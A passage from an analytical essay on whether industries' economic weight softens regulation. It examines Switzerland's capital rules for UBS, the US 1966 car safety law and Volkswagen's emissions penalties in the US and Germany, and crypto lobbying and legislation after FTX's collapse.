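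Switzerland had already adopted this rule once, formally requiring banks to make the same full deduction from 2013. But in 2011 the two big banks had told a parliamentary committee that, without relief, the new regime would raise their capital requirements to 26% of risk-weighted assets for Credit Suisse and 23% for UBS. The government therefore told the financial regulator, FINMA, to grant exemptions under certain conditions, and the full deduction never applied to either bank. The government replaced it with a milder rule in 2019. This is the strongest Swiss evidence for the claim that economic importance weakens regulation. After the first crisis, the authorities relaxed the requirement for the banks whose failure would do the most harm, because those banks would have found it the most expensive.

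### From 100% to 90%

In June 2025 the government announced measures that could have raised UBS's capital requirements by as much as $26 billion. Bloomberg's *UBS Gets Sign of Support from Swiss Lawmakers in Capital Row* divides this into $23 billion for foreign subsidiaries and $3 billion for changes in how banks count assets such as software. The government could change the asset rules by ordinance, without a vote in parliament. It softened those changes in April 2026, after most respondents to a consultation had objected and parliamentary committees had urged it to stay closer to international standards. It still wanted foreign subsidiaries to be 100% backed by CET1 capital, but proposed phasing this in over seven years.

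UBS preferred a plan that a group of lawmakers drew up in December 2025. The plan would let the bank cover up to half the value of its foreign subsidiaries with AT1 bonds, which are written off or converted into shares if the bank gets into serious trouble. Look (2025) reported in *Parlamentarier machen Kompromissvorschlag für UBS-Kapitalanforderungen* that UBS's share price rose to its highest level since 2008 on the news. On 31 August 2026 the upper house's economic committee backed a version of this 50/50 plan by ten votes to two. UBS (2026) welcomed the committee's willingness to consider alternatives to the government's "extreme proposals".

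The Bundesrat objected that the plan would raise CET1 backing only from 45 to 50 cents per dollar. AT1 bonds currently absorb losses only when the group's CET1 ratio falls to 7%, about half its present level, or when the state steps in. Customers and investors would probably abandon the bank well before then. The bonds could be redesigned to take losses earlier, but investors would want more interest, and the bonds would lose much of their advantage over shareholders' money.

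The table compares the options, using UBS's own estimates of the extra capital. The last column is a simplified calculation of what would happen if UBS wrote off 60% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries, as Credit Suisse did. The government forecasts that the subsidiaries will be worth $37 billion after UBS has brought home some capital from abroad, so the loss would be about $22 billion.

| Option | CET1 per dollar of subsidiaries | Extra capital needed | Loss falling on capital for the parent's own business |
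|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | About $0.45 | None | $12 billion |
| 50/50 plan | $0.50 | $13 billion, which could all be AT1 | $11 billion |
| Upper house | $0.90 | $16 billion | $2 billion |
| Government's bill | $1.00 | $20 billion | None |

On 23 September 2026 the upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90%, against its committee's advice. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, had asked senators to support that figure if they would not accept 100%. She also urged them not to repeat the mistakes made after 2008, according to Swissinfo's *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*.

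The law is not final. On 24 November the lower house's economic committee backed 90% by 13 votes to 12, with a strong minority in favor of 80%. It rejected the government's 100% by 17 to 7, as Moneycab's *Kommission will fast so strenge UBS-Kapitalregeln wie der Bundesrat* reported. It also asked the government to look into a different way of valuing foreign subsidiaries, which could reduce the capital UBS needs. The full lower house is due to debate the bill on 16 December, according to the share-news article *UBS Aktie vor dem Showdown am 16. Dezember*. If it agrees with the upper house, parliament can finish the bill this year. Otherwise the two chambers will probably not settle their differences until March 2027, and a referendum could follow.

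### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the extra capital required under the 90% rule range from $15 billion to $18 billion, mostly because they include different things. UBS's estimate of $16 billion covers the 90% rule alone. The $18 billion in Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentsausschuss fordert dickere UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026) is the total for all the new rules, including $2 billion for the ordinance already adopted, a figure UBS gave in WealthBriefing.

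The government's method gives a slightly lower result. At the capital ratio UBS aims for, the parent already backs about half of the $37 billion, or $18.5 billion. Backing 90% would take $33.3 billion, an increase of about $15 billion. Swissinfo gives the same figure but attributes it to UBS. Adding $2 billion for the ordinance makes $17 billion, which matches the estimate by Goldman Sachs and Citigroup analysts in Bloomberg's *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat*, though they may have calculated it differently.

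The 100% plan would raise the parent bank's capital requirement by about $20 billion, but the Bundesrat put the shortfall at only $9 billion because the parent held more capital at the end of 2025 than its own target required. The same method gives a shortfall of about $5 billion for the 90% rule. Keeping the $9 billion that the parent had set aside for dividends to the group's holding company would have closed the gap under the 100% plan. UBS replies that the rule is still costly for a bank that already has the capital, since it can no longer distribute that money or use it to grow.

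### The case against the rule

UBS blames Credit Suisse's weak capital mainly on concessions from the regulator, FINMA. In 2017 FINMA let Credit Suisse use a "regulatory filter" that made its parent bank look stronger than it was. Without it, UBS argues, the parent would have missed its capital requirements in 2021 and had to act much earlier. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the filter had hidden the parent's weak capital. The Bundesrat accepts that the filter existed but points out that, even without it, selling the foreign businesses would have reduced the parent's capital. Enforcing the old rules properly might have prevented the crisis, but it would not have removed the weakness that made those businesses hard to sell.

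The banks' trade association has argued that Credit Suisse ran out of cash, not capital, according to Family Wealth Report. The bank did run out of cash in its final days, but customers are more likely to withdraw money if they doubt a bank's capital. The government has proposed separate rules on emergency funding. UBS supports preparing collateral in advance but opposes having to hold more cash and other liquid assets.

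UBS also argues that full backing would insure against an absurd event, in which every foreign subsidiary loses its entire value at once. This argument misses part of the problem, because under the present rules the parent's capital ratio falls from the first dollar of loss. It has some force for smaller losses, however. In the Bundesrat's own scenarios, UBS's parent would stay above its expected minimum if the subsidiaries lost 25% of their value, though not if they lost much more.

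The competitiveness argument is mostly about cost. UBS estimates that 100% backing would cost it about $1.6 billion a year, roughly a fifth of its 2025 profit of $7.8 billion, and that it would pass some of this on to Swiss customers through more expensive or scarcer credit. The estimate assumes that shareholders would demand nearly the same return from a safer bank, which Bank of England officials disputed after 2008. The Bundesrat argues that UBS could not pass on the cost of its foreign business to Swiss borrowers without losing them to other banks. That is less convincing now that UBS has absorbed its largest domestic rival.

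UBS warns that a small country with unusually strict rules will lose business. Hong Kong overtook Switzerland in 2025 as the largest center for managing foreigners' wealth, according to a consultancy report that UBS cites. The United States is proposing to lower capital requirements, and the Bundesrat admits that its own requirements would probably be slightly stricter than comparable rules abroad. But it expects UBS's capital ratio to stay within the range of its international competitors, and thinks that cautious wealthy clients may prefer a safer bank.

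Some cantons, the regional governments that share in the taxes banks pay, sided with UBS and rejected the bill in the consultation, as did business associations and two political parties. They feared for UBS's competitiveness and the wider economy. UBS said that "most cantons" had objected, but the Bundesrat's summary mentions only "some", and the canton of Basel-Landschaft welcomed the plan in its reply, *Änderung Bankengesetz und Eigenmittelverordnung* (2026). The responses are a poor measure of opinion because organizations with the most at stake are the most likely to write.

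### Why the threat to leave has not prevailed

UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, said in November 2025 that Switzerland was having an "identity crisis" over its role as a financial center. The bank's management has since hinted that it might look for a friendlier regulator abroad, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*. People close to the bank told Reuters that it was studying whether the rules would justify moving its headquarters and would present its conclusions in early February 2027. UBS earns about two-thirds of its revenue abroad, so it appears to have a strong outside option, like HSBC in 2008. But HSBC only had to refuse an offer of money, while UBS would have to move its legal home and find another country willing to take responsibility for it.

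UBS's departure would also be less frightening to a government that worries about the bank's size. Switzerland would lose tax revenue and head-office jobs, but its taxpayers would no longer bear the risk of so much foreign business. The bill's supporters openly cited the bank's size as a reason for strict rules. The parliamentary inquiry had recommended that future rules reflect the size of the remaining global bank and that officials give more weight to financial stability. The Bundesrat used these recommendations to justify going beyond international standards.

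Two rescues in fifteen years made the danger easy to believe. Lawmakers did not have to rely on UBS's word about what it could afford, because the SNB and FINMA both supported the government. According to Swissinfo, the SNB said in July 2026 that UBS already had enough capital to meet the 100% requirement and could keep paying shareholders during the transition. Keller-Sutter made the same point before the September vote, arguing that the real choice was between strengthening the Swiss parent and paying dividends. UBS concedes that its ability to build up the capital "has never been in question", so it is hard for the bank to threaten to cut lending.

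Voters may also make the final decision. Under Swiss law, 50,000 signatures can force a national vote on an act of parliament, and the Social Democrats have indicated they might call one if parliament weakens the rules too much. The possibility of a vote makes it harder for the bank to wait for public attention to fade and then settle the matter quietly in committee.

UBS has still won something, because the government's bill would bring its equity to only about 6% of total assets, whereas in May 2023 the lower house had supported a proposal for 15% at big banks. *SP-Stellungnahme zur Änderung von Bankengesetz und Eigenmittelverordnung* (SP Schweiz, 2026) calls the bill insufficient. The softer ordinance and the cut from 100% to 90% came after the bank and its allies had argued about competitiveness for months. Since the lower house's committee backed 90% by a single vote, the full chamber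 could still choose a lower figure.

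## Car makers: the American safety law of 1966 and the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015

In 1966, when Congress was writing its first car safety law, one American in six worked in the car industry, for its parts suppliers or in servicing vehicles, according to a Senate report. The law passed with no votes against it. Half a century later, Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in many countries. The United States, where it employed few people, punished it far more heavily than Germany, where it was one of the largest employers. The 1966 law contradicts the claim that an industry's economic importance holds back regulation, but the Volkswagen case seems to support it.

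Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, quote the Senate's figure and call the car industry of 1966 the largest segment of the private sector. The industry's share of output was smaller than its share of jobs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Motor vehicle output* puts sales of American-made vehicles at $35.6 billion in 1967, and a companion table puts the rest of GDP at $825.2 billion, so vehicles made up about 4% of the economy. The Senate's job count also included garages and parts makers. General Motors made about half of the country's cars. Its former president told senators in 1953 that he had long thought the country's interests and the company's were the same.

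### From road deaths to a federal law

Cars killed people a few at a time, so there was no equivalent of the crash of 2008. In 1947 President Truman said that the previous year's 33,500 road deaths would have shocked the whole world if they had happened together in one community, according to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, a government history. Regulation's *Twenty Years of Federal Auto Policy* (1985) reports that deaths per mile driven fell for decades until 1961, then began to rise. About 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965.

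Car makers blamed crashes on drivers and bad roads. In the 1950s, doctors who treated crash victims began to distinguish the crash from a "second collision", in which people hit the steering wheel, the dashboard or the windshield. Whatever caused the crash, a manufacturer could make the second collision less deadly with padding, stronger door latches and a steering column that collapsed on impact. This gave the government a reason to regulate the car as well as the driver.

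Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on car safety in March 1965, with a young lawyer named Ralph Nader as an unpaid adviser. Few reporters came to the first sessions, and officials from several departments said they saw no need for a larger federal role. In July, Senator Robert Kennedy asked GM's leaders how much they spent on safety research. They eventually said $1.25 million, and Kennedy then made them admit to a profit of $1.7 billion. Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* (2021), an article critical of Nader, points out that the $1.25 million covered only research outside the company. GM later put its total safety spending, including testing, engineering and driver training, at $193 million a year, or about 11% of its profit instead of 0.07%, but the correction came too late to help.

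Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, accused car makers of putting style and profit before safety, and attacked GM's Corvair in particular. The book attracted little notice at first, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). GM then hired private detectives, who asked Nader's acquaintances about his personal life. Newspapers exposed this in March 1966, and on 22 March GM's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a televised hearing. The book became a bestseller. Federal tests later found that the Corvair handled at least as well as some comparable cars, so one of Nader's best-known accusations was probably wrong.

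The scandal probably made the law stricter, but it did not create it, because President Johnson had sent Congress a safety bill on 2 March, before the apology. Johnson's bill gave the government discretion to set standards, which might have applied only from the 1970 models. Congress required the first standards by 31 January 1967, in time for the 1968 models. That spring, Time reported that Congress was ready to pass a much stricter law than anyone had thought possible a few months earlier.

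The industry tried to prevent federal regulation. John Bugas, a vice president of Ford, proposed that car makers police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. He said that fear of antitrust prosecution had kept the companies from sharing safety information. The next day the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Warren Magnuson, read out a letter in which the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the department was investigating the companies for cooperating to suppress devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The industry also asked Congress to make the government work through a commission of the states. The Justice Department warned that this would leave the timing of new safety devices largely to the manufacturers, and the Senate refused the request.

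The Senate passed its bill by 76 votes to 0 on 24 June. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the House approved its own version by 371 to 0 in August. It then approved the final text by 365 to 0. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September. The act required manufacturers to meet federal standards and tell owners about safety defects.

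The industry won some concessions despite the unanimous vote. The Senate committee dropped criminal penalties for executives at the industry's request, according to Papers Past's *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S*, a newspaper report from June 1966. The law also capped fines at $1,000 for each violation and $400,000 for a related series. GM earned $400,000 in about two hours at the rate of profit it had reported to Kennedy. The first standards were also likely to be cheap to meet, because the committee expected them to copy the government's requirements for its own cars, which the four big manufacturers already met.

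### Why so large an industry lost

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Fluctuating Fortunes* that business has most political power when its economic power is under threat, according to a summary in Kirkus Reviews (1989). In the boom of the 1960s, consumer and environmental groups won one law after another. After the oil embargo of 1973, growth slowed, companies hired more lobbyists, and the Carter and Reagan administrations softened car safety rules to help a struggling industry.

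Vogel's explanation conflicts with Block's because it suggests that officials feel free to ignore business confidence whenever growth seems secure, not only in a war or a deep depression. In March 1966, while the Senate was considering the safety bill, car makers sold 846,710 vehicles, a monthly record. It would have been hard to convince senators that safety rules would soon ruin the industry. Whether officials think an industry is fragile may therefore matter more than its size.

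The evidence from later years is more mixed. Vogel (1983), in *The Power of Business in America*, thought that business influence was probably weakest in the recession of 1974–75, when the economy was weak but the oil embargo and Watergate had turned the public against powerful institutions. Some economists have tried to test the idea by comparing the number of pro-consumer and pro-producer decisions at different stages of the business cycle, and found more help for producers in slumps. *Government Policy Toward the Automobile Industry* (1992) objects that this method counts large and small decisions alike and cannot explain why officials take up new issues.

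Car makers also had very little instrumental power. A 1989 book on car safety, summarized by NCJRS (1989), a US government library service, describes the 1966 law as a failure of corporate strategy as much as a success for the consumer movement, because the four big companies had little presence in Washington. Waldman, in *Fluctuating Fortunes*, a review of Vogel's book, says that businesses then relied on old ties to a few powerful lawmakers. The case is close to a natural test of whether great economic weight protects an industry with few lobbyists, and the industry lost. This suggests structural power does not work as automatically as Lindblom and Block supposed, at least when officials do not believe that investment is at risk.

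The 1966 law is an imperfect test of whether an industry's economic importance holds back regulation, because GM had also made itself unpopular. Quillette quotes the journalist Dan Cordtz, who reported in Fortune that many supporters of the law considered GM's conduct the main reason Congress was willing to pass a tough bill. Elizabeth Drew wrote in the Atlantic Monthly that politicians had simply discovered that car safety was good politics. If GM had left Nader alone, Congress might have passed something closer to Johnson's original bill.

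GM's shares fell from $105 early in 1966 to $66 at the end of the year, according to Quillette, which blames the safety campaign. The whole stock market fell that year, so the campaign can't explain all of the loss. GM was the country's most admired industrial company, but the fall in its shares did not lead any member of Congress to vote against the safety law.

### What became of the safety rules

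The agency that Congress created, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued most of its important early standards within a few years and then slowed down. Mashaw and Harfst report that it lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted practical evidence that a technology worked, but the agency was trying to require technology that was not yet in wide use. No major new standard for passenger cars took effect between 1974 and 1986.

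Some of the retreat had little to do with the industry's importance. One rule led manufacturers to fit their 1974 models with a device that stopped the car from starting until the driver buckled up. Safety campaigners thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned the agency from requiring it. The same law strengthened the agency's power over recalls and made manufacturers repair defects for free. Recalls were more popular than rules, although manufacturing defects cause only a small share of accidents.

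The industry had also learned to use its economic weight. In 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, required manufacturers to install air bags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population made wearing seat belts compulsory. Car makers then campaigned for state seat belt laws. According to the 1992 article on car policy, their opponents charged that GM had told states it would not consider them for its new Saturn factory unless they passed such a law. If the charge was true, GM was openly offering investment in return for a weaker federal rule, which it had apparently not tried in 1966.

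The Levin Center cites an estimate by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, that lower death rates saved 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. Mashaw and Harfst are more cautious, because the agency's own research suggests that much of the improvement would have happened without its standards.

### Volkswagen in the United States

The Volkswagen case can be used to compare how two governments responded to the same misconduct. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

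Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the case public on 18 September, and Volkswagen soon said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

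In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion over about 475,000 cars with 2.0-liter engines. About $10 billion of this was for owners, who could sell their cars back at their pre-scandal value and also receive roughly $5,100 to $10,000 in cash. Another $2.7 billion went to projects to reduce pollution, and $2 billion to charging stations and other support for electric cars. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice, to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and to accept an outside monitor for three years.

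### Volkswagen in Germany

Germany had much more to lose. Its car industry directly employed about 800,000 people, and Volkswagen was the largest manufacturer. The state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, held a fifth of the company's voting shares and two seats on its supervisory board.

The German authorities acted on the fraud. In October 2015 the federal motor transport authority rejected Volkswagen's plan for voluntary repairs and ordered it to recall 2.4 million cars. But the repair was mostly a software update, and the government did not make the company compensate owners. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, in Lower Saxony, fined Volkswagen €1 billion for failing to supervise its staff. The fine covered 10.7 million cars sold around the world.

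| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Affected cars | About 590,000 | About 2.4 million |
| Main penalty | $4.3 billion | €1 billion, for cars sold worldwide |
| Penalty per car | About $7,300 | About €90, or €420 if German cars alone are counted |
| Terms for owners | Offer to buy back most cars, plus cash | Software update, then payments to some owners from 2020 |

The per-car figures are rough, because the German fine was not limited to cars sold in Germany. Prosecutors also fined Audi (€800 million) and Porsche (€535 million), which are part of the same group. With these fines included, the total is just under €1,000 per car in Germany, still a small fraction of the American figure. The American settlement with owners is harder to compare, because Volkswagen got cars back in return for much of the money.

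German owners waited years for compensation. In 2020 Volkswagen settled a group case brought by consumer organizations, offering up to €830 million to as many as 260,000 people, or €1,350 to €6,257 each. These owners kept their cars, but they were only about a tenth of those affected. That May, Germany's highest civil court ruled that an owner could return a car and recover the price, minus an amount for use. Owners who never made a claim got only the software update.

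The two countries differed less in how they treated individuals. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017, one for seven years. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, who was chief executive when the scandal became public, faced charges in both countries. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, and his poor health halted his German trial soon after it began in 2024.

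### The European vote of October 2015

The clearest sign of restraint came less than six weeks after the EPA's announcement. European law limited new diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, but officials checked this only in the laboratory. On 28 October 2015 a committee of national officials decided how strict to make a road test that the European Union had been preparing. New models could emit 2.1 times the legal limit on the road (168 milligrams) from September 2017, and 1.5 times the limit (120 milligrams) from 2020.

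The European Commission had proposed a smaller allowance in its draft of the rule. The car makers' trade association and the governments of car-producing countries, including Germany, pressed for a larger one. The Netherlands voted against the compromise because it was too lax. Members of the European Parliament tried to veto it in February 2016 and lost by 323 votes to 317. Public attention to car emissions had never been higher, but a technical committee that few people had heard of made the important decision. Culpepper's quiet politics can evidently continue during a front-page scandal if the details are obscure enough.

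The rule's defenders had a reasonable case. Many diesel cars were emitting several times the legal limit in ordinary driving, and no law had effectively stopped them, so a road limit of 168 milligrams would force many manufacturers to cut their cars' emissions even though it was more than double the legal limit. Portable measuring equipment was also less accurate than laboratory equipment.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and a European court ruled in 2018 that the Commission had no power to relax the limit in this way. The EU's highest court overturned that judgment in 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case.

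### Other explanations for the gap

The two countries' legal systems account for much of the difference. The American Clean Air Act allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, with no overall cap like the one in the 1966 safety law, so Volkswagen could in theory have owed about $18 billion on its smaller diesels alone. American owners could also sue together. German law doesn't recognize corporate crime. It allowed a maximum fine of €5 million for negligence, and the other €995 million of the Braunschweig penalty was an estimate of what Volkswagen had gained. Germany had no suitable procedure for a mass consumer claim until November 2018, when it introduced one largely because of this scandal.

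The pollution limits also differed, at about 43 milligrams per kilometer in the United States and 180 for most of the affected cars in Europe. Volkswagen argued for years that its software was legal in Europe, and the EU's highest court did not rule against such software until December 2020.

The car industry's importance had some influence on these laws. German governments could have introduced class actions or corporate criminal liability earlier, and business groups had opposed both. But the same laws applied to companies in unimportant industries, so they were not simply a favor to car makers.

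The number of affected cars may be the best rival explanation. At the American settlement's rate of about $31,000 per car, Volkswagen would have owed about $74 billion for the affected cars in Germany and over $260 billion for the roughly 8.5 million across the EU. Even the German total could have bankrupted it. Diesels made up about half of new car sales in the EU, where governments had encouraged them with lower taxes on diesel fuel, but only a few percent in the United States. American officials could demand that Volkswagen buy back nearly every car because there were so few. This explanation overlaps with economic importance, since a company that sells millions of cars in a country tends to employ many people there.

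The United States may also have been harsher because Volkswagen was foreign. On 17 September 2015, the day before the EPA's announcement, GM settled a criminal case over faulty ignition switches that it had linked to 124 deaths. It paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement and did not plead guilty. The government had rescued GM from bankruptcy six years earlier. Toyota, however, a Japanese company, had received the same kind of agreement in 2014 for hiding safety defects, and had paid $1.2 billion. Volkswagen had also lied to regulators for over a year, and its employees had destroyed documents.

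In December 2023 the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over illegal emissions software in pickup trucks, the largest civil penalty in the history of the Clean Air Act. That was about $1,700 for each of roughly 960,000 trucks, compared with about $2,500 per car for the equivalent part of Volkswagen's penalties. Cummins did not have to plead guilty. Nationality may therefore explain some of the gap between American and German treatment of Volkswagen, but American regulators were willing to punish a domestic company for similar conduct.

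A firm that makes most of its money abroad can more easily turn down an offer, as HSBC did in 2008, but its foreign earnings help it much less when it is liable for past conduct. Volkswagen made most of its money outside the United States, but it had already sold the cars there, and American courts could hold it responsible for them even if it left. It was also trying to sell more vehicles in the country.

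### Europe's later rules

Europe eventually tightened its system. Before the scandal, a manufacturer could choose which national authority approved a new model, and the approval was valid throughout the EU, so countries could compete for this business by being lenient. The Commission could not test cars and fine manufacturers itself. In December 2016 it began legal action against Germany, Britain and several other member states for failing to set or apply proper penalties for cheating.

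A new approval law, adopted in 2018 and in force from September 2020, lets the Commission carry out its own checks, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. On paper this is close to the maximum American penalty. The allowance in road tests fell to 43% above the limit under a 2018 revision, and to 10% for new models from September 2023. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The American antitrust chief had made much the same complaint about Detroit's car makers in 1966.

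## Cryptocurrency after FTX: political money without economic weight

Banks had economic weight and political money in 2010, while the car makers of 1966 had great economic weight but few lobbyists. Cryptocurrency companies, by contrast, provided few jobs and very little credit to ordinary businesses but became some of the biggest corporate spenders in American elections. A cryptocurrency is a digital token, such as bitcoin, whose price depends mainly on what other people will pay for it. The industry's worst scandal was the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022. After that, Congress took more than two and a half years to pass any law on cryptocurrency. Regulators sued the largest companies but later dropped most of the cases.

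### The collapse of FTX

FTX let customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency, and ran its main business from the Bahamas. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told customers that it kept their deposits separate from its own money, but he moved billions of dollars to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* puts the theft from customers at more than $8 billion, and the losses of investors and lenders at another $3 billion. Some of the stolen money went to political candidates in both parties. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023. An appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The bankruptcy estate has promised most customers more than their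 accounts were worth in dollars when FTX failed, though they missed the large rise in prices that followed.

FTX's collapse did little damage outside the crypto industry. In *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023) put the fall in the value of cryptocurrencies after the bankruptcy at $200 billion. That is less than 1% of annual US GDP, and the losses were spread among investors around the world. The researchers also compared countries where many people used crypto trading apps with countries where few did. If the losses had hurt the rest of the economy, share prices should have fallen further over the following week where the apps were popular. The relationship was weak at best, whereas the 2008 crisis had caused a deep slump.

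American officials reached the same conclusion at the time. The minutes of the FSOC (2022), the council of regulators that the Dodd-Frank Act created, record that only firms with direct ties to FTX and crypto assets had suffered and that financial stability was unaffected. But one California bank that held deposits for crypto companies, Silvergate, could not recover from the withdrawals and announced in March 2023 that it would wind down and repay its depositors.

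### Lawsuits and stalled bills

Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried had lobbied for a Senate bill to make the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises derivatives, the main regulator of crypto trading. The bill never reached a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a much larger agency that polices the sale of shares and bonds, acted under existing law instead. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, argued that most tokens were securities, so exchanges had to register with the SEC and meet its standards. In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, and Coinbase, the largest in the United States. Coinbase replied that the SEC was enforcing rules it had never written. In November Binance pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case over money laundering controls and sanctions, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

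The House passed the FIT21 bill in May 2024 by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favor. Much like the bill Bankman-Fried had favored, it would have given the CFTC most of the job of regulating cryptocurrency. The Senate did not take it up. Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had sponsored the failed cap on bank size, was a critic of the crypto industry.

### Fairshake

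Fairshake is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, spent about $195 million on the 2024 elections. Fairshake's main donors in that campaign were Coinbase (about $93.5 million), the payments company Ripple ($45 million) and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (about $67 million together), according to Frances, in *Ripple News*. The SEC was suing Coinbase and Ripple. Coinbase had about 3,400 employees at the end of 2023, so it gave roughly $27,000 per employee.

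Advertisements from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, on advertisements that portrayed her as a hypocrite for taking campaign money from bank, oil and drug company executives. Porter lost the March 2024 primary. Other politicians could learn from the press who had paid for the advertisements and why, so spending heavily on one race could influence members of Congress who were never attacked. AI companies copied the method in 2025.

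Fairshake also supported friendly candidates in both parties. It spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan, and both won. It spent the most, about $40 million, to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Brown in Ohio. Afterwards Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

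### What changed after the 2024 election

The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. It ended its cases against two other exchanges, Kraken in March and Binance in May. In August it settled the last appeals in its long dispute with Ripple, which still had to pay a $125 million penalty. The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry.

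Congress then passed the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers need a license, must hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and must publish their holdings each month. They may not pay interest to holders. The Senate first blocked the bill on 8 May 2025. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Stablecoin legislation hits roadblock in Senate* (2025), Democrats wanted stronger consumer protection and a ban on officials profiting from stablecoins, because Trump's family had just gone into the business. Dayen (2025), in *Crypto Bill Fails for Now, but Democratic Deal Remains Intact*, predicted that they would settle for cosmetic changes. Six weeks later the Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and Trump signed it on 18 July. The law did not stop his family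 from issuing a stablecoin.

The industry wanted a second law more, the Clarity Act. This successor to FIT21 would have divided oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and required exchanges to keep customers' assets apart from their own. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 to 134. On 15 September 2026 it won only 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, and no Democrat voted for it. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the main dispute, over a clause to stop presidents and other elected officials from profiting from crypto while in office. Trump had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in 2025. Republicans offered to make officials sell "significant" holdings, but Democrats did not trust the Justice Department, which would have enforced the clause, to act against a sitting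 president.

Senator Mark Warner, who had helped negotiate the stablecoin law, said he voted no because of the President's conflict of interest (The Block, *Clarity Act preliminary vote falls short in Senate amid ethics fight*, 2026). He also said negotiators had nearly settled the hardest questions about law enforcement and national security. The President's business interests may have helped the industry at the SEC, but they kept it from getting the law it wanted most.

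Regulators are acting without the bill. In March 2026 the SEC and the CFTC jointly classified 18 tokens, including bitcoin, as commodities, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act*, and both agencies are now writing rules. Moreno thinks rulemaking can achieve 80% of what the bill would have done, but French Hill, the bill's House sponsor, objects that such rules are open to lawsuits and are not permanent, according to The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026) reported that the two House Democrats, who favor a new version of the bill, said on 1 December that it would need ethics provisions.

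### Did the money change the rules?

Ripple's chief legal officer says the industry's position is "night and day" compared with two years ago. CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, which quotes him, links the stablecoin law to the dozens of friendly lawmakers whom the industry helped elect in 2024. There are good reasons to doubt that the industry's money was the main reason the law passed.

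The industry's largest gain, the end of the SEC's lawsuits, resulted from a change of president. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. Trump had promised the industry that he would fire Gensler, and any Republican president would probably have chosen a more lenient chairman. Coinbase and Ripple did give to Trump's inaugural fund, but his own crypto ventures gave him a direct financial interest in lighter enforcement regardless of donations.

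Republicans won 53 Senate seats in 2024, so they would have taken over the Banking Committee even if Brown had kept his seat. Trump won Ohio by 11 points, while Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown may well have lost even without Fairshake's spending. In California, Porter finished far behind two other candidates, and Fairshake's $10 million is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

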